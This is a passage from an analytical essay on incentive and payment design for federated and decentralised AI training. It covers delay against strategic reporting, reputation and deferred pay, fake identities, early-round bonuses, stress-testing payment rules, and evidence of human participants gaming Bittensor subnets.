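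Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, study a participant of this kind. It knows the coordinator's algorithm and values a reward in the next round at γ times the same reward now, where γ is below 1. The coordinator sees only the participant's reports and its own results. Their remedy is delay: the coordinator waits ℓ rounds before it lets a report influence its rules. Meanwhile it either repeats the current rule or uses a dummy rule that ignores the reports. If no reward is larger than B in either direction, lying now can gain the participant at most

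2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ).

If rewards can reach €100, keeping this gain below €10 requires a delay of 51 rounds when γ = 0.9 and 757 rounds when γ = 0.99. Delay therefore works well against impatient participants but poorly against hospitals that plan years ahead, especially in a training run of five rounds.

With this delay and a method for learning the participant's preferences, the coordinator's total shortfall again grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The shortfall is measured against the best rule for a short-sighted participant whose preferences the coordinator knows. The proof covers a single participant whose type changes at random every round, so it doesn't apply to a hospital whose costs stay the same for years.

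DRAM already delays the use of most reports because it changes payments only between periods. But reports from the end of a period affect the next period almost at once, so a patient participant would lie then. A coordinator could leave the last ℓ rounds of each period out of its estimates, and the safety margin should cover the small remaining gain from lying.

### Reputation, exclusion and deferred pay

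Repetition also gives the coordinator new ways to discourage cheating. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya add four layers to ordinary federated learning, one of which records trust and reputation. Such a record deters cheating only if it affects future income. The threat of exclusion works only if honest work pays more than it costs, because a hospital that just breaks even loses nothing when the coordinator excludes it.

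Suppose a run has five rounds and each pays €1,000. Honest work costs a hospital €600 per round and skimped work costs €120. The coordinator catches skimping half the time and excludes the hospital from later rounds, but the hospital keeps what it has already received. In the last round, the hospital has no later profit to lose, so it skimps and keeps €880. In round four, skimping saves €480 and puts an expected €440 of last-round profit at risk, so it skimps again. In the first three rounds, the expected loss of later profit is more than €480, so it works honestly.

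Deferred pay removes this end-of-run problem. If the coordinator pays only after round five, and pays nothing to a hospital it has caught, skimping in the last round puts €5,000 at risk. Even in round one, the expected loss of that round's pay alone is €500, more than the €480 that skimping saves. But each hospital has to finance €3,000 of work and trust the coordinator not to invent an accusation. A neutral party could hold the money.

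These tools are much less effective when one party can open many identities. An excluded participant can return under a new name with a clean record. Even with deferred pay, an identity that returns the model unchanged has a 1 in 32 chance of passing five independent checks and collecting €5,000, so it earns €156 on average for almost no work. A hundred such identities would earn €15,600 on average. A refundable deposit of a little over €161 per identity would remove the profit. The coordinator can check hospitals against the legal register, but it can't do this for anonymous phones.

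Loyalty rewards need the same care. *ChainLearn* (2026), a blockchain scheme for federated learning, adds a bonus of 500 per round served, up to 2,500. If the cap applies to an identity's lifetime total, a participant earns no further bonus after round five and would gain by registering again under a new identity. The scheme ties each registration to a cryptographic signature, which proves that someone controls an address but doesn't prove that they have only one. It also leaves self-reported reliability figures unverified, so a participant could collect the bonus just for attending.

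Gauntlet, the scheme that Lidin and colleagues used to pay strangers for training a language model, squares scores to discourage participants from splitting their computing power among several names. It subtracts the group's lowest score from each score, squares the result and pays in proportion. If scores rise in proportion to computing power, ten graphics processors under one name earn 10² = 100 units, while ten names with one processor each earn 10 in total. But extra computing power usually brings diminishing returns. If the score rises only with the square root of computing power, both arrangements earn 10, and if it rises more slowly than that, splitting earns more. A coordinator that copies this rule should measure how scores grow with computing power before choosing the exponent. Squaring also shifts income from small honest participants to large ones.

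### Paying more for early work

Some rounds matter more than others. Neural networks appear to go through *critical learning periods* early in training, when poor data do damage that later training can't fully repair. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Reward Right Time for Federated Learning*, design a mechanism, R3T, that pays more during this period. Each participant receives a salary plus a bonus of

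t × h(j) × e,

where t is its capability, e the amount of data it uses and j the round it joins. The factor h(j) is 1 + ϑ/ln(2j) during the critical period and 1 afterwards, and ϑ sets how generous the early bonus is.

If using e units costs e²/2, the participant's best choice is e = t × h(j), so its bonus is t²h(j)². With t = 1 and ϑ = 1, a participant that joins in round 1 has h = 2.44, so it supplies 2.44 units and earns a bonus of 5.97. If it joined in round 10, it would supply 1.33 units and earn 1.78. After the critical period, it would supply 1 unit and earn 1. The coordinator offers these terms as a menu of contracts, and more capable participants choose to join earlier.

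The salary in the model makes little sense as printed. Nguyen and colleagues assume that a participant's time costs it β times its salary, with β above 1, so a higher salary leaves both the participant and the coordinator worse off. Salary differences still help by keeping less capable participants out of the early slots. But the coordinator would do best to pay the least capable type no salary, whereas Nguyen and colleagues raise that salary in their derivation until the participant only breaks even.

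In simulations with 15 participants, R3T gave the coordinator a payoff 7.2% higher than a menu that ignores timing and 23.1% higher than a fixed price per unit of effort. Nguyen and colleagues then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. R3T reached its target accuracy in about 20 rounds, compared with about 61 for conventional federated learning, which they describe as an improvement in convergence time of up to 300%. It also used 5.2% to 47.6% fewer participants in total.

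The experiment supports the claim that good data is valuable early on, but it doesn't show that the bonus attracts such data, because the experimenters assumed that the simulated participants would respond rationally and join early. The algorithm also changes how many participants it selects, doubling the number each round during the critical period and then halving it, so the speed-up doesn't come from payments alone.

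Nguyen and colleagues assume that participants send truthful updates, and they leave free riding to future work. This is a serious gap, because an early bonus also raises the reward for early cheating. However, R3T settles payments only when training ends, so a coordinator can credit early work at a higher rate and still cancel the payment if an audit later finds a problem. The bonus depends on the round of training instead of the participant's record, so a participant can't regain it by registering again later.

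### Testing the rule before using it

A coordinator can find many of these weaknesses with a spreadsheet. It should first list what a participant could do instead of honest work: skip training, train partly, return the old model, copy a peer, misstate costs or data, distort an update, register twice, or leave halfway through. It should then calculate what the participant would earn from each option under the actual payment code, including the caps, rounding and deadlines that a theorem leaves out.

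As an example of the test-based bonus, suppose training costs a hospital 2 (all amounts are in thousands of euros) and raises its chance of passing the test from 0.5 to 0.9. Under rule A, the hospital pays a fee of 2.5 and receives 5.5 if it passes. Under rule B, it pays 3.6 and receives 7 if it passes.

| What the participant does | Expected gain, rule A | Expected gain, rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Trains honestly | 0.45 | 0.70 |
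| Skips training | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Trains honestly, but at a cost of 2.4 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Trains honestly, but passes with probability 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Trains honestly on unusual patients and passes with probability 0.6 | −1.20 | −1.40 |
| Registers ten times and never trains | 2.50 | −1.00 |
| Trains once and submits the model under ten names | 22.50 | 25.00 |

Rule A fails as soon as the cost or the pass rate is slightly worse than expected, because skipping training then pays better. It also gives idle identities a profit, which a participant can multiply by registering more names. A coordinator who checks only the first two rows would miss both problems. Rule B fixes them, but neither rule stops a participant from selling one model ten times. To prevent that, the coordinator has to verify identities or give each registration different work. Both rules also drive away the hospital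 with unusual patients.

Three details make such a test more reliable:

- **Large deviations.** *SEDULity*, which has verifiers replay random stages of training, shows why small ones are not enough. In a simulation with few checks and no penalty, a participant's average reward first fell and then rose as it trained more honestly. A designer who tried only slight shirking would have missed the profit from doing no honest training at all. With five of 1,000 stages checked, a penalty of 5% of the reward was enough to make honesty pay.
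- **Combinations of lies.** Han and colleagues compared honesty with every fixed way of swapping labels. With three labels there are 26 of these, but with ten there are ten billion. The designer can avoid this by finding the best false report for each observed label separately, which takes 90 comparisons.
- **Realistic beliefs.** Participants should draw their costs from one common population, and some should know that they are unusual. The truthfulness test of FACT, the lottery-based scheme, placed every participant at the median and so missed the gain from lying.

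The designer should next test groups of two, three and more participants who choose their reports together and share the proceeds. The test should also let one participant divide a fixed amount of computing among several names. If payments depend on peers, it should include participants who agree to submit uninformative reports.

The coordinator should also measure how often it penalises honest participants, counting by participant as well as by item. Prime Intellect, a company that organises AI work on other people's hardware, has published a rare figure from live use. In its SYNTHETIC-2 run, contributors generated four million samples with language models, and a check called TOPLOC tested whether they had used the right model. The company reports 37 wrongful penalties, or 0.000925% of samples. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) had reported no false positives in its own tests.

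That false alarm rate is very low, but its effect depends on the punishment. In a training run, Prime Intellect removed contributors from the pool when they submitted invalid files. If a single false alarm led to removal and errors were independent, an honest contributor with 10,000 samples would have a 9% chance of being wrongly removed. A second check before removal would add little overhead.

Before launch, the coordinator can also pay outsiders to break the rule in a small trial. After launch, the warning signs include:

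- scores that rise while performance on fresh, secret cases doesn't;
- near-identical updates from different names;
- updates that help no more on a participant's assigned data than on other data;
- a jump in registrations after a rule change;
- growing agreement between participants without greater accuracy on occasional trusted labels;
- departures concentrated among participants with unusual data.

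Crucible Labs, which works on the paid AI network Bittensor, argues that operators must monitor activity constantly and need a standard procedure for handling claims that someone has exploited the rules. A published procedure also protects honest participants from rivals who might accuse them to get them removed.

### Paid training on open networks

Most of the field evidence comes from Bittensor, a blockchain that pays for AI work in its own currency. It divides the work among *subnets*, each with its own task and payment rule. Participants called miners do the work, and validators score it.

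The best-documented cases are the two training runs by Lidin and colleagues. Gauntlet's scores come from the change in the shared model's loss, but that change varied so much between rounds that they switched to rankings. In each round a validator compared five participants and updated their ratings, much as chess ratings change after a tournament. The validator then multiplied each rating by a running record of whether the participant's update helped more on its assigned data than on random data. This record fell by a quarter if an update was late or malformed, or if the participant's model differed too much from the validator's, so four failures in a row reduced it to 32% of its earlier value. Only the 15 highest-scoring updates entered the average.

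The 1.2-billion-parameter run lasted 20,000 rounds. In the first half, loss fell faster than in a conventional run with the same number of machines, which Lidin and colleagues take as a sign that payments led participants to process more data or tune their settings. This is plausible, since the supplied program left time to spare in each round. But they couldn't measure how much data anyone used, and no comparable group trained under a different payment rule. On three standard tests, the finished model scored within one percentage point of the conventional one. Lidin and colleagues also admit that a malicious update could do harm once before the sender's score reflected it, and they limited the harm by scaling all updates to the same size.

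In the later 72-billion-parameter run, Lidin and colleagues counted an average of 24.4 participants submitting updates and 16.9 whose updates the system used. The system rejected poor or faulty work as well as suspected copies, and it accepted at most 20 updates per round, so the gap doesn't measure cheating. At least 70 different identities contributed. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can pass from one participant to another. But the true number could be lower, because one party could have held several identities. Participation fell short at one stage, and they had to lengthen the training schedule to reach the planned amount of data.

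Developers' own accounts contain more detail about cheating but few numbers. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) report in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that an earlier subnet gave all its rewards to the best model, which encouraged miners to hoard models. The replacement pays each miner in proportion to its measured work. Will Squires of Macrocosmos, the company behind IOTA, says in a trade-press interview (TAO Daily, *An Interview with Will Squires from Macrocosmos*) that participants exploited the company's networks "left, right and centre" and that the company now attacks its own designs before release.

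ORO's *how we stop miners from abusing our incentive mechanism* describes a related case, in which miners build shopping assistants instead of training a shared model. Within weeks, programs that looked up stored answers dominated the leaderboard with scores above 90%. When ORO blocked plain-text answers, some miners hid them with simple ciphers. ORO doesn't blame the miners, since it had in effect paid for high scores rather than good shopping. Miners in a training network with a fixed test set are likely to exploit it in the same way.

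Operators divide the money in different ways. According to TAO Daily's *From Exploits to Excellence*, the Gradients subnet responded to cheating by moving to open competition and paying miners according to how far they outperform the others. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* reports that when the subnet behind the 72-billion-parameter run had no model to train, it destroyed 95% of the miners' rewards and gave the rest to the top miner, or destroyed everything if it detected an exploit. During the run it had destroyed half.

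Winner-takes-all pay makes sense when only the best entry is useful, such as the fastest version of a program. It works poorly for joint training, because the fifteenth-best update still improves the average and the participant who sent it needs a reason to stay.

These networks also expose participants to risks that the theory usually leaves out. The blog Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* reports that Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-parameter run, left Bittensor on 10 April 2026 over a governance dispute, and that the network's currency fell by about 15%. After such a fall, a participant that had spent €90 to earn currency worth €100 would lose €5, even if both the participant and the coordinator had kept every promise.

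Validators also need incentives. On Bittensor, they can save effort by copying other validators' published scores. One proposed remedy is to keep scores secret until copying them is no longer profitable.

### The missing experiment

None of this evidence isolates the effect of an incentive on real participants. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) comes closest in scale, with nearly two years of data from all active subnets. It recommends tying rewards more closely to performance, which suggests that the link was weak. But miners chose their own subnets, and the subnets differed in many ways besides their payment rules, so the data can't show what a different rule would have done. There is even less evidence for newer designs. *MAGNET* (2026) reports that its reward system passed software tests but had not yet faced hostile participants on a public network.

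An open network could run the experiment fairly easily by randomly assigning each newcomer to one of two payment rules, giving both groups the same tasks, and comparing their work using secret tests and replayed training. It would have to randomise by owner where possible, since one person might otherwise register in both groups and keep the better offer.

No published study appears to measure whether offering model access in exchange for contributions changes what members of company consortia contribute. Peltonen and Chomutare describe building such a network across nine Nordic and Baltic institutions, but they don't cover the effect of a reward. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya consider healthcare networks well suited to a central server that also distributes rewards, but this is a judgement about design.

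Small consortia are also hard to experiment on. If a network randomly assigns three of its six hospitals to a new rule, there are 20 ways to choose the three. Even if all three then do better work than the other three, that result would occur by chance one time in 20. Switching the rule on and off within each hospital would provide more comparisons, though habits formed under one rule may carry over to the next. Several consortia could also agree on one protocol and pool their results.
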